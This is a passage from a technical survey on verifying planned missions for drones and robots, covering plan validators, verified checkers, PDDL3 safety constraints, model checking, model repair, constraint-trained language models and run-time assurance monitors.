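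Correcting simulated results with paired real flights helps in estimating an average success rate but helps much less with rare failures. Even if simulation and reality agree in all of ten pairs, they could still disagree in up to 26 percent of missions, by the same formula as before. In a simulator without wind, the drone would fly safely through the gap a million times, and the correction would reveal the error only if one of the paired real flights also went through the gap.

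Operators can also use simulation to look for failures. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its simulated tests near the boundary where a robot's expected success rate is 50 percent, to learn which conditions make it fail. For a drone, such a search could vary the wind, battery level and payload together and find combinations that no pilot has tried. The search favours difficult conditions, so the share of these tests that fail is not the failure rate in normal use. Engineers can check each failure against the action model, which may reveal a missing precondition or a fact that the vocabulary lacks.

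## What plan validation proves

Test missions take time, and an operator can fly or simulate only some of the missions a planner might produce. Plan validation is much faster. It automatically checks whether, according to a given model, a plan can run and reach its goal.

### Checking a plan by hand

Suppose a drone has to inspect a tower and return home. Its starting state is {at(d1, home), charged(d1), calm(home), calm(tower)}, and the goal is that inspected(tower) and at(d1, home) both hold. The plan has three steps:

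| Step | Action | Preconditions | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fly(d1, home, tower) | at(d1, home), charged(d1), calm(tower) | at(d1, home) | at(d1, tower) |
| 2 | Inspect(d1, tower) | at(d1, tower) | nothing | inspected(tower) |
| 3 | Fly(d1, tower, home) | at(d1, tower), charged(d1), calm(home) | at(d1, tower) | at(d1, home) |

Before each action, the validator checks the action's preconditions against the current state. If they all hold, it removes and adds the listed facts and moves to the next action. Here every step passes, and the final state is {at(d1, home), charged(d1), calm(home), calm(tower), inspected(tower)}. It contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid.

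In general, a plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid from the starting state s₀ if, for every i from 1 to n,

pre(aᵢ) holds in sᵢ₋₁, and sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ Del(aᵢ)) ∪ Add(aᵢ),

and the goal holds in sₙ. The order of the update matters. Fly(d1, home, home) both deletes and adds at(d1, home). Deleting first leaves the drone at home, while adding first would leave it nowhere.

A validator can also report where a plan fails. If the inspection came before the outward flight, the plan would fail at its first step, because at(d1, tower) is not in the starting state. If the plan left out the inspection, both flights would pass and only the goal check would fail.

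Checking this plan takes seven lookups for preconditions, five changes to the state and two lookups for the goal, however many drones and sites the operator has. Finding a plan can take much more work. With ten charged drones at a hundred calm sites, each drone can fly to any of 99 other sites or do one inspection. That gives 1,000 possible actions at every step and a billion sequences of three actions. Planners avoid trying most of them, but no known method does so efficiently for every problem. Some plans are very long, such as the 1,048,575 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, but the validator still needs only one pass through the plan.

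### Time, concurrency and tolerance

Real flights take time and overlap. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) describes the version of PDDL that added durations and numbers for the 2002 International Planning Competition. The organisers had about 5,000 plans to check. In this version, an action can have conditions that must hold at its start, at its end or throughout. A plan gives each action a starting time and a duration.

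Whenever an action starts or ends, the validator checks the conditions for that start or end, and the conditions that must hold throughout any action still running. It also checks that simultaneous changes do not interfere. Two changes interfere if one alters a fact that the other requires, or if one adds a fact that the other deletes.

Suppose the flight to the tower takes eight minutes. The drone's arrival makes at(d1, tower) true at minute 8, and the inspection requires that fact, so it cannot start at exactly minute 8. In VAL, the validator that most planning competitions use, the user sets a minimum gap between the two events. If the gap is 0.01 minutes, VAL rejects an inspection that starts at minute 8.001. The validator in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) accepts any gap above zero and calculates with exact fractions.

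Fox and Long required a gap because no controller can measure time with unlimited precision. They argue that a plan which depends on such precision should not count as valid. A gap of 0.001 minutes is 60 milliseconds, which may be shorter than the drone's software can guarantee. An operator who uses the exact check should therefore set a minimum gap separately, based on how precisely the drone keeps time.

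If an action must happen at minute √2, a plan written in decimals can't state the time exactly, so a plan validator needs a tolerance to accept 1.41. The same tolerance might let a battery level of 19.99 percent pass a minimum of 20 percent. Fox and Long consider this reasonable because the model only approximates the world.

Quantities that change continuously are harder to check, because a limit can hold at both ends of an action and fail in between. If a model gives a drone's height after t minutes as 60t − 10t² metres, the height is zero at take-off and after six minutes, but it reaches 90 metres halfway, breaking an 80-metre limit. The validator has to solve an equation to detect this. Fox and Long judge this feasible for linear and quadratic changes that do not affect one another, while more complicated changes may be impossible to check automatically.

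### Bugs in the checker

A validator is itself a program and can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich examined two validators, VAL and INVAL, in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018). VAL is written in C++ and optimised for speed. INVAL, by Patrik Haslum, follows the definition of PDDL more closely but runs much more slowly.

VAL accepted some invalid plans because it could confuse two facts whose object names run together into the same letters. If an action required P(OA, OB), VAL treated P(O, AOB) as satisfying it, since both pairs of names spell OAOB. In a fleet of drones, the same bug could make VAL approve a takeoff by drone D from site AB because drone DA was at site B. VAL also rejected some valid plans containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition problems. INVAL's fault was less dangerous. With its type checker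 on, it never finished if the object types were defined in a circle.

VAL could accept a wrong plan, and none of the competition problems had revealed this. Abdulaziz and Lammich take this as a reason to prove a validator correct instead of relying on tests. They wrote their definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The definition takes 50 lines, against 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL, though these counts are only roughly comparable because the three programs support different features. At 50 lines, the definition is short enough for a person to read and judge whether it correctly describes a valid plan.

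The definition is too abstract to run, so Abdulaziz and Lammich also wrote an efficient program and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets the definition. The program took at most five seconds on any plan in their tests, while INVAL took up to 51.

The proof does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files. If the parser dropped a precondition, the proven part would correctly check the plan against the wrong model. Users must also trust Isabelle, the tools that turn the verified program into machine code, and the definition. Abdulaziz and Lammich tested the definition by proving properties that any sensible version should have, such as that carrying out a properly typed plan never produces a malformed state.

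Abdulaziz and Koller extended this work to actions with durations. They proved that their program follows a simplified definition of a valid temporal plan. In their tests, its results matched VAL's on every plan. It was slower than VAL but never took more than a second.

### Proofs beyond a single plan

When a planner returns nothing, it may have established that no plan exists, run out of time or hit a bug. When it returns a plan, anyone can check the plan to confirm that the problem has a solution. To show that no plan exists, a program has to produce a separate certificate. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that such certificates can be exponentially long in the size of the problem.

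Their system handles problems with durations and whole numbers in four steps:

1. A program replaces the parameters with particular objects, so that Fly becomes a separate action for each drone and pair of sites.
2. An encoder translates the problem into timed automata, which are simple abstract machines with clocks. If a plan exists, these machines can reach a special goal position.
3. A fast search program, TChecker, tries to show that they cannot reach it and produces a certificate.
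4. A separate checker examines the certificate.

Isabelle has checked that the encoder and the certificate checker are correct. If the machines cannot reach the goal position, no plan exists. A bug in TChecker can make the system crash or stop without an answer, but it cannot make the system accept a false certificate. Users still have to trust the program in the first step and the PDDL parser.

The system proved 75 of 397 test problems unsolvable, ran out of time or memory on 311, and gave no verdict on the other 11. The best tool without such a proof, a model checker called nuXmv, handled 146.

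When a drone mission has no plan, a certificate can rule out a planner bug as the reason, but not an error in the model. For example, if a learned version of Fly keeps the unnecessary precondition that the destination is uninspected, the system could certify that a drone cannot return to an inspected home site, although it can. A certificate for a complete model would avoid this problem, but complete models may need alternative preconditions, and this system accepts only conditions that must all hold.

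Other proofs cover a whole family of missions. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, to write a program that produces a plan for any mission in a domain, and to prove that the program always works. Lean, another proof checker, accepted proofs for 12 of 13 benchmark domains. Further checks ensured that the language model had not altered the theorem or added its own assumptions.

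A person still has to supply the action model and state which missions the proof must cover. For the drones, the program might fly to each requested site, inspect it and fly home. With the correct Fly action, a proof would have to assume that every site on the route is calm. If Fly lacked the precondition calm(to), Lean could accept a proof without that assumption, and the theorem would then cover infinitely many missions, including flights into high wind.

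### Checking a plan against its own model

Validating a single plan has the same problem. Suppose the learned model omits calm(to) and the tower is windy, so the starting state is {at(d1, home), charged(d1), calm(home)}. The planner returns the same three steps as before. Step 1 passes because it now requires only that the drone is charged and at home. Steps 2 and 3 also pass, and the final state contains both goal facts.

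VAL accepts this plan, and so does the validator proved correct in Isabelle. Both are right, because the plan is valid according to this model. But the real drone meets high wind on its way to the tower. With the correct Fly action, either validator would have rejected the plan at step 1.

A correct planner returns only plans that satisfy the conditions the validator checks, so its plans pass whether the model is right or wrong. Passing validation is therefore no evidence that the model is right, no matter how many plans pass.

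If the validator rejects a plan, the planner, the validator or the software that passes the plan between them has a fault. The check is worthwhile because planners are large, heavily optimised programs. Abdulaziz, Schäffeler and colleagues have also produced a planner with a proof of correctness. Validating that planner's plans against the same model can find faults only in the parts that the proof does not cover.

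### Checking a plan against something else

An operator can validate the plan against a different model. If an engineer has used the aircraft's manual to write a separate version of Fly, with calm(to) as a precondition, the validator rejects the flight to the windy tower. This check is less useful if the two models are likely to contain the same error.

Suppose each model has a one in ten chance of omitting calm(to). If the errors are independent, checking against the second model catches the omission in nine cases out of ten. But both models may come from the same description of the work, with no mention of wind. The second model might then omit calm(to) in eight out of ten cases where the first does, and the check would catch only two in ten.

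Two action models can share errors in several other ways. The programs that learn them may use the same flight records, in which no pilot flew in wind. Splitting those records in half and learning a model from each half does not help, because neither half includes a flight in wind. The programs may also use the same list of predicates, or readings from the same faulty anemometer. One language model may write both action models, or two language models may have been trained on much the same texts.

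If the two models disagree about whether a plan is valid, at least one is wrong, and an engineer can look for the cause at the step where the plan fails. If they agree, the operator still needs a reason to believe the models do not share an error.

A flight simulator can provide a more independent check because it calculates forces and positions instead of looking up preconditions. If someone has set the right wind speed at the tower, the simulator can expose the missing precondition even if every symbolic model omits wind.

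The operator can also validate the plan against the pessimistic model that SAM learns. If the assumptions of SAM's safety proof hold, a plan that passes will work in the environment, even if it came from a pilot, a language model or a planner using a less pessimistic model. Plans made with SAM's model already have this guarantee, so the check is mainly useful for plans from other sources.

A plan that SAM's model rejects might still succeed, because the model may contain unnecessary preconditions. If the vocabulary has no term for wind, or a wrong reading has made SAM delete the precondition calm(to), even SAM's pessimistic model accepts the flight to the windy tower.

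### Plans written by language models

Validation finds more errors when the plan comes from a program that may break the action model's rules. A conventional planner applies those rules as it builds a plan, but a language model writes the plan as text and may include an action they forbid.

Language models have become much better at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa (2025) used a validator to check solutions to 360 newly created tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. A conventional planner that runs out of time returns no plan, but a language model can return one that looks complete and does not work. A validator catches such a plan before a robot carries it out.

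Most systems validate a plan after the language model has finished it, then return any errors for correction. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, check plans while the language model is still reasoning:

1. The system pauses when the language model writes a word that often marks a change of direction, such as "wait" or "alternatively". It does this at most 20 times, and checks once more when the reasoning ends.
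2. In a temporary copy of the reasoning, the language model writes out the plan it has developed so far, and VAL checks it.
3. If the plan is valid, the system stops the reasoning and returns the plan. If every action is possible but the plan does not yet reach the goal, the reasoning continues.
4. If an action breaks a rule, the system adds a description of the error to the reasoning. If the same kind of error appears at three checks in a row, it tells the language model to reconsider the whole approach.

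The researchers tested three small reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 100 problems in each of five domains. The table gives the share of problems solved:

| Method | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt without a validator | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Stopping at the first valid plan, without feedback | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% |
| Feedback on finished plans, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
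| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| SafeInferCom, up to three rounds | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Feedback from the validator helped more than stopping early. For the middle-sized model, feedback on finished plans worked better than a single round of SafeInferCom, but combining the two worked best at every model size.

Stopping early helps when a language model finds a valid plan but then spoils it by continuing. With one attempt per problem, the largest model failed on 86 of the 500 problems, and in 29 of those failures it had already found a valid plan. But 27 of the 29 were in Miconic, the domain about lifts, so this may be less common in other domains.

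The plan that the system extracts from the language model sometimes differs from the plan in the model's reasoning. In a sample of 128 checks, the extracted plan matched the researchers' reading of the reasoning 87.5 percent of the time. A mismatch can lead to misleading feedback, but it cannot make the system return an unchecked plan, because the system returns a plan extracted during the reasoning only in the exact form that VAL accepted.

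Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 500 problems, so an operator with a PDDL model and a planner that can handle it gains nothing from SafeInferCom on tasks like these. Xu and colleagues intend it for tasks that have a checker but no suitable planner. Their example is VirtualHome, a simulated household, where they built a checker on a simulator that tracks objects and their relations. With the middle-sized model, the success rate rose from 20 percent in one attempt to 59 percent with SafeInferCom and 69 percent with further rounds. Reaching 69 percent required more than six times as much generated text as the single attempt.

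Xu and colleagues state that any guarantee holds only for the task description given to the validator. It does not cover omissions from the model, errors in translating the task into symbols, or failures of perception and execution. The method also assumes that actions always have the same result and that the full state is known. In the PDDL tests, "unsafe" mostly meant that a precondition failed. If the model of Fly omitted the precondition calm(to), the system would therefore classify a flight into high wind as safe.

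Feedback based on a wrong model can even lead the language model to replace a good plan with a bad one. In the example of the ridge with a windy gap, suppose the language model first proposes the safe route round the end. If the operator forgot to list one of the links on that route, the validator rejects the plan. The language model may then propose flying through the gap, and the validator accepts that plan if the action model lacks calm(to).

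The researchers also demonstrated the system on a robot arm that stacks blocks, but they did not measure a success rate. A vision-language model turned a photograph of the blocks into the starting state, and the arm carried out a plan that VAL had accepted. If the vision-language model had misidentified the top block, VAL would have checked the plan against the wrong arrangement.

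## Plans that can be executed and plans that do no harm

A safe action model guarantees that plans will work as predicted, but a plan that works can still hurt someone. The operator therefore needs separate rules about what must not happen.

Suppose people are working in a yard between the drone's home and a tower. The drone can reach the tower in two flights through the yard, or in three by way of a meadow and a quarry. All the sites are calm, and the goal is inspected(tower). The planner returns the shortest plan:

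1. Fly(d1, home, yard)
2. Fly(d1, yard, tower)
3. Inspect(d1, tower)

A plan validator accepts the plan because every precondition holds and the plan reaches its goal. The real drone would carry it out without a fault, but it would pass low over the workers.

### A rule that must always hold

PDDL3, the version of PDDL introduced for the fifth International Planning Competition, lets engineers attach constraints to the whole course of a plan. With a predicate occupied(site), the missing rule is:

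```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?d - drone ?s - site)
    (not (and (at ?d ?s) (occupied ?s))))))
```

The word "always" applies the rule to every state the plan passes through. After step 1, at(d1, yard) and occupied(yard) both hold, so a validator that supports PDDL3 rejects the plan. A planner that supports PDDL3 routes the drone through the meadow instead. The rule also covers the starting state, so if a technician is standing beside the drone at home, no plan can satisfy it. The engineer would then need an exception for a drone on the ground. Other PDDL3 constraints require a condition to hold at some point, or before another one does.

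An engineer could instead add "the destination is not occupied" to the preconditions of Fly. But drones can fly over people, and SAM will delete the precondition if the recordings include even one such flight. The deletion is correct, because preconditions describe what the drone is able to do. A rule against flying over people belongs in a constraint, which the learner does not change.

### From predicted states to real ones

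With a safe learned model, a constraint that holds in every predicted state also holds during execution, which is partly why Mordoch and colleagues call such models safe.

People can break this link because SAM's proof assumes that only actions change facts, and people move by themselves. If the workers happened to leave for lunch whenever a drone played a warning message, SAM would wrongly learn that playing the warning clears the site. Someone therefore has to check during the flight that the site is still empty.

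The link can also fail when every prediction is correct. Suppose the drone can fly directly from home to the tower on a route that passes over the yard. The plan is now Fly(d1, home, tower) followed by Inspect(d1, tower). The drone is at home before the flight and at the tower after it. Neither site is occupied, so the constraint holds in every state of the plan, even though the drone flies over the workers in the yard.

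The model has no state in which the drone is over the yard. An engineer can add one by splitting the flight into a departure and an arrival. The departure makes over(d1, yard) true, the arrival makes it false, and a second constraint forbids a drone from being over an occupied site. To learn this version of the model, a program needs recordings of the drone's position during flights as well as before and after them. Alternatively, software can check the planned flight path itself for people.

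### Checking every plan that a model allows

Validating a plan against a constraint checks only that plan, whereas a model checker covers every plan from a given start by searching all the states the actions can reach. If it finds a state that violates the constraint, it returns the sequence of actions that leads there, called a counterexample.

A planner can also check whether a rule can be broken, by taking the forbidden state as its goal. Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning Task Shielding* that any plan the planner finds is a way to break the rule, and that the rule cannot be broken if the planner proves no plan exists. Engineers have used this approach to look for flaws in computer networks and cryptographic protocols.

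The number of states to search can be enormous. One drone and five sites give 5 × 2^5 = 160 combinations of the drone's position and the sites already inspected. Ten drones and a hundred sites give 100^10 × 2^100, or about 10^50. Model checkers can avoid listing every state, but the number of objects still limits them.

Some of the earliest work came from space missions. Engineers tested the Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, on chosen scenarios and validated it against models. Another team verified the safety of the science agent's design for the Earth Observing-1 satellite. Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri, in *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning*, describe related studies of models written for HSTS, the Remote Agent's planning system. In 1998 Penix, Pecheur and Havelund simplified such models so that a model checker could search them. Khatib,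 Muscettola and Havelund later translated them into timed automata to check whether two conditions could ever hold together and whether a given condition was reachable.

### Adding the goal to the search

A model checker may return a dangerous sequence that no planner would produce. Shrinah and Eder give an example from an earlier study of a planning model for a science mission. The planner had to schedule five activities that each produced a block of data. The buffer could hold four blocks, and two other activities could empty it. The model checker found a sequence that used both of these at the start, when the buffer was already empty, which later left no room for the fifth block. A planner would never return this sequence, because it has to schedule all five activities and the sequence includes only four.

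Such false alarms can lead engineers to restrict a model unnecessarily, and they can hide real faults. Shrinah and Eder therefore count a sequence as a counterexample only if it breaks the rule, reaches the goal and contains no shorter sequence that would also reach the goal. Their method has four steps:

1. Check that the goal is achievable.
2. Translate the action model into the language of a model checker.
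3. Block every action once the goal holds, because a planner would stop there.
4. Search for a sequence that breaks the rule p at some point and also reaches the goal g.

For the last step, the engineer asks the model checker to verify

p′ = ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g),

where F means "at some point". If the checker finds no counterexample, every sequence that reaches the goal satisfies the rule throughout. If it finds one, the sequence breaks the rule on the way to the goal.

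Shrinah and Eder also claim that every counterexample the method returns is free of unnecessary steps, but their proof does not establish this. Suppose the goal is to inspect the meadow. The drone could fly to the yard, return home, fly to the meadow and inspect it. This sequence breaks the rule before reaching the goal, so the checker may return it, although the last two actions alone would have achieved the goal. The method can therefore still raise false alarms, but it misses no dangerous plan as long as the planner stops when it first reaches the goal.

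A planner can replace the model checker in this method too. The engineer keeps the mission's goal and adds the negation of the safety rule as a PDDL3 constraint, so the planner searches for a plan that puts a drone at an occupied site at some point. The search has to be exhaustive, because stopping early without finding such a plan does not prove that none exists.

The researchers tested both versions on a competition domain about cave diving. A diver uses one oxygen tank for each swim and each photograph, and must never be underwater away from the entrance with no full tank within reach. The mission is to photograph the first location inside the cave and return to the surface. They ran four checks:

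| What the search requires | Result |
|---|---|
| Only that the rule is broken | The diver swims in with one tank and drowns |
| The photograph, without the return | The diver takes the photograph and drowns |
| The whole goal, with actions allowed afterwards | The diver finishes the mission, goes back in and drowns |
| The whole goal, with no actions afterwards | No counterexample |

The model checker Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL agreed on every check they both ran, but only Spin ran the third one. The last result shows that the model is safe for this diver, this cave and this goal.

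Two further experiments measured how the goal constraint affected the number of states examined, using artificial models made of counters, each with about a million states. In the first, the researchers varied the error's distance from the start. When the error came before the goal, an ordinary search stopped at the error, while the goal-constrained search had to continue to the goal and so examined more states. In the second, where the model contained no error, Spin examined fewer states with the goal than without it, because it didn't have to search beyond the goal. MIPS-XXL examined more with the goal once the goal was over three steps away, because the added constraint made its model more complicated.

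### When the goals change

Each goal-constrained check covers one goal and one starting state. An operator with ten sites can request 1,023 different combinations of inspections, and each combination needs a separate check for every starting position of the drone and every set of occupied sites. Shrinah and Eder consider this limit acceptable because planners also solve one problem at a time. They also expect many applications to need only a few kinds of goal, but an inspection company's list of sites may change every day.

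The second cave-diving check shows why a search without the full goal is still useful. Shrinah and Eder dismiss its counterexample because a legal mission includes the return to the surface, but a planner could produce that plan if someone left the return out of the goal. A drone that loses its data link may also receive a new goal halfway through a mission, and the new plan would then start from a state that nobody has checked.

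If a search without a goal finds no way to break the rule from a given starting state, the result covers every mission from that state. If it does find a way, the operator can repeat the search with each planned mission's goal to see whether any of those missions is affected.

Some checks leave the starting state open as well. Cimatti and colleagues described several, although Shrinah and Eder later stated that every existing method needs a particular starting state. These checks can establish, for example, that an action can never run or that two actions can never overlap. An operator could use one to confirm that no drone can fly to a site during maintenance there. The program by Cimatti and colleagues proved that the actions in every domain of the 2014 planning competition were executable, but it could not handle full-sized problems from the competition.

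For some rules, an engineer can avoid the search by checking each action once. If no single action can lead from a state that satisfies the rule to one that breaks it, no sequence of actions can either. Suppose the operator's planner does not support constraints, so the engineer adds the precondition "the destination is not occupied" to Fly in a finished copy of the learned model. Fly can then bring a drone only to an empty site, and Inspect does not move anyone. The rule therefore holds for every goal and any number of drones, as long as it holds at the start and people stay where the model says they are.

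### Repairing a model from counterexamples

When a plan works in the model but fails in reality, engineers can use it to correct the model. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that does this automatically. The program takes the faulty model, plans that should work, and plans that should fail, each of the latter marked with its first impossible action. It then finds the smallest set of preconditions and effects to add or remove so that every plan works or fails as it should.

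Suppose Fly lacks the precondition calm(to), and a flight from home to the windy tower fails. Seven true-or-false facts describe the drone and the two sites. A new precondition requiring any one of them to differ from its value at take-off would rule out the flight, so there are seven possible single-change repairs, including "the destination is calm", "the destination is already inspected" and "the drone is not charged".

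One successful flight that began in the same conditions, except for a calm destination, leaves calm(to) as the only possible repair, because the other six would have ruled out that flight. In larger models the program works in rounds. It proposes a small repair, finds the plans that still give the wrong result, works out which further changes could correct them, and proposes a new repair that takes these into account. Finding the smallest repair is NP-complete even for actions without parameters, so no known method is fast in every case. In two test domains with faults modelled on common robotics problems, the program found every fault.

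This method does not apply to the flight over the yard, because the drone can carry out that plan. Pozanco and colleagues address harmful plans by changing the actions until no plan reaches a forbidden state. In one version, a planner looks for a plan that reaches that state, the program tries changes that would block it, and these steps repeat until no such plan remains. The program may add preconditions to an action, shorten the list of facts the action makes true, or lengthen the list of facts it makes false. None of these changes can create a new way to reach the forbidden state.

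But a repair with the fewest changes can make the model wrong. To keep drones out of the occupied yard, the program could add a precondition to flights that go there or, with equally few changes, delete the effect that puts the drone in the yard on arrival. After the deletion, the model would predict that the drone was nowhere while the real drone hovered over the workers. Pozanco and colleagues note that the best repair depends on what the actions mean. Their definition also does not require useful missions to remain possible. If a model is supposed to describe reality, it is better to repair only its false predictions and leave rules about harm as constraints.

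### Training language models to respect constraints

Planners that support constraints can be slow. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared OPTIC, a planner that supports PDDL3 constraints, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 48 block-stacking problems of increasing size. OPTIC solved 22 within five minutes each, and GPT-5.2 solved all 48. They then trained smaller language models to write plans that obey constraints.

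They added safety constraints to four planning domains, solved the problems with OPTIC and kept only plans that VAL accepted. The language models first learned to imitate these plans. In a second stage they wrote their own plans and received rewards according to VAL's verdict. Only unreadable plans scored lower than plans that broke a safety constraint. The table gives averages over 200 test problems:

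| Language model | Training | Plans that succeeded | Plans that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Imitation | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Imitation and rewards | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-8B | None | 0% | 4% |
| Llama-8B | Imitation | 72% | 6.5% |
| Llama-8B | Imitation and rewards | 85.5% | 2% |

The violation rates can be misleading. Llama-8B's plans broke more constraints after imitation than before any training, because most of its earlier plans were unreadable or failed before they could break one. The rates also come from test problems in the same four domains as the training problems. Qwen3-14B's violation rate rose from 0.5 to 4 percent when it received the problems in ordinary prose.

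An overlapping group investigated which training examples help most. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, first solve a problem without any constraint, then add one that rules out the solution but leaves another possible. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on equal numbers of correct plans:

| Training problems | Plans that reached the goal | Share of those that broke a constraint |
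|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 17.5% | 80% |
| Constraints, half of which changed the solution | 56% | 5.4% |
| Constraints that all changed the solution | 59.5% | 0.8% |

A constraint that never changes the plan teaches little, since a model can satisfy it by ignoring it.

Many of the constraints in these tests only set an order, such as tightening one nut before another or putting down a laptop before a clock. The results measure how well the models follow stated rules, which may have little to do with preventing injuries. Training also guarantees nothing about the next plan, so Xu and colleagues still check each plan before a robot runs it. In 30 trials with a robot arm, the verifier accepted 19 plans from the fully trained model. The arm completed 14 of them and failed the other five because it placed a block badly or could not reach the top of the stack.

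### Constraints mined from acceptable behaviour

Sometimes nobody can state a safety rule precisely. For example, operators may agree that a robot should keep a comfortable distance from pedestrians but disagree on how many centimetres that is. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) extracts such limits from recordings of acceptable behaviour.

The recordings contain no examples of bad behaviour, so the researchers create some by altering them, for instance by making a vehicle go faster or bringing a robot closer to people. They specify only which direction of change is worse. A search guided by a language model then looks for a simple formula that the original recordings satisfy and the altered ones break. The formula is in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities such as speed and distance change over time. It can therefore cover the path between two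 symbolic states, which is where the PDDL3 rule missed the workers in the yard.

In EvoPlan, a language model writes a PDDL plan, VAL checks it, and navigation software turns each action into a path. The robot follows a path only if it satisfies a formula derived from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. The formula contains 17 limits, including a minimum clearance of 0.48 metres.

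The researchers also used the formulas to override the choices of other navigation programs in simulation. In a driving test, collisions fell from 14 to 4, and completed routes fell from 32 to 30. In 1,839 indoor trials among people, the share that ended in a collision fell from 38.1 to 18.5 percent for one program and from 30.1 to 5.2 percent for another. On a real wheeled robot, a separate distance monitor triggered the changes of plan, so those runs did not test the mined formula.

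Nukapotula and colleagues tested the formula itself on 1,696 simulated contacts with people and 2,599 periods without contact. It missed 48 percent of the contacts and raised a false alarm in 22 percent of the other periods.

The system is likely to miss kinds of harm that nobody thought to simulate. When the researchers left out the altered recordings for one kind of behaviour, the formula became much worse at detecting it. For misjudging how crowded a place was, it kept only 4 percent of the improvement those recordings had provided. Missing sensors also weaken detection. Without the measurements of pedestrians, detection of behaviour that disturbed them fell from 90 to 33 percent.

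A constraint mined from recorded flights can turn a bad habit into a rule. If pilots regularly fly ten metres above people, a ten-metre limit fits the recordings, whether or not it is safe. If the sites were empty on every recorded day, the recordings don't show how to fly around people. An operator who wants no flights over people can write that rule directly. Mining is more useful for suggesting a distance, which someone must then compare with how far the drone could drift in a gust or fall after a motor failure.

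## Checking the model during execution

Model checking and plan validation finish before take-off. An execution monitor is software that keeps checking while the drone flies. One kind compares sensor readings with the action model's predictions. Another doesn't use the action model and instead enforces a fixed limit, such as a minimum distance from obstacles or the edge of a permitted area (a geofence).

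### Comparing predictions with observations

Suppose the drone has to inspect a tower and come home. Its plan is Fly(d1, home, tower), Inspect(d1, tower), Fly(d1, tower, home). The monitor checks each action's preconditions before the action starts and its effects when the action ends.

Some systems don't check whether an action had its intended effects. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a bowl, then moved its empty gripper to the plate. EvoPlan, a system by Nukapotula and colleagues, checks an action's preconditions and route, then records the effects listed in the PDDL domain without confirming that they occurred. A drone program written this way would record at(d1, tower) even if the drone stopped short of the tower, and the drone could then take a photo that misses its subject.

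A monitor can also check what the rest of the plan still needs. Let Nᵢ be the facts that must hold after step i for the remaining steps to work. After the last step, these are the goal facts. For earlier steps, the monitor works backwards:

Nᵢ₋₁ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Nᵢ \ Add(aᵢ)).

This is enough for a plan that has passed validation, because no action in it destroys a fact that a later step needs. For the tower mission, the formula gives:

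| Moment | Facts that the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| Before take-off | at(d1, home), charged(d1), calm(tower), calm(home) |
| On arrival | at(d1, tower), charged(d1), calm(home) |
| After the inspection | at(d1, tower), charged(d1), calm(home), inspected(tower) |
| Back home | at(d1, home), inspected(tower) |

If the wind rises at home while the drone is at the tower, the precondition of Inspect still holds, but the table shows that the drone can't return as planned. The monitor can react before the drone uses more of its battery.

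In *ConditionNET*, Sliwowski and Lee (2025) trained a small neural network to judge from a camera image whether the preconditions or effects of the current action hold. They recorded 406 successful and 138 failed attempts by a robot arm at tasks such as pouring and wiping, and kept 30 percent of the data for testing. The network detected failures with 97 percent accuracy on this test data and 89 percent on recordings of a different robot. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 75 percent of the time on the first robot's data.

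Failures are usually rarer in daily use than in such a dataset, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 1 percent of actions fail and a monitor correctly classifies 97 percent of failures and 97 percent of successes. In 10,000 actions, it catches 97 of the 100 failures and raises 297 false alarms, so about three in four alarms are false.

### Enforcing a fixed limit

Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical systems may have to meet a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. Run-time assurance avoids having to prove that a complex controller is safe. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a decision module monitors the machine and hands control to a simple, verified fallback when the machine nears a limit. *GURU* (2026) traces this architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha.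 ASTM International describes run-time assurance for aircraft in its standard practice F3269.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a surveillance drone. Its decision module checks the drone's state every Δ seconds. If any possible command could take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ seconds, the fallback takes over. The window is 2Δ because the next check is Δ seconds away and the fallback needs another Δ seconds to act. The main controller resumes control once the drone is well inside the safe region.

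A drone that approaches a geofence at 10 metres per second and runs a check every Δ = 0.15 seconds flies 3 metres in 2Δ. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so the fallback has to take over at least 13 metres from the fence. At 20 metres per second the distance is 46 metres, and a tailwind makes it longer.

In 104 hours of simulated flight over a city, the fallback took over 109 times, each time avoiding a potential failure. The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched in time, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. The simulation was easier than a real city because it had no wind and the drone knew the position of every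 obstacle.

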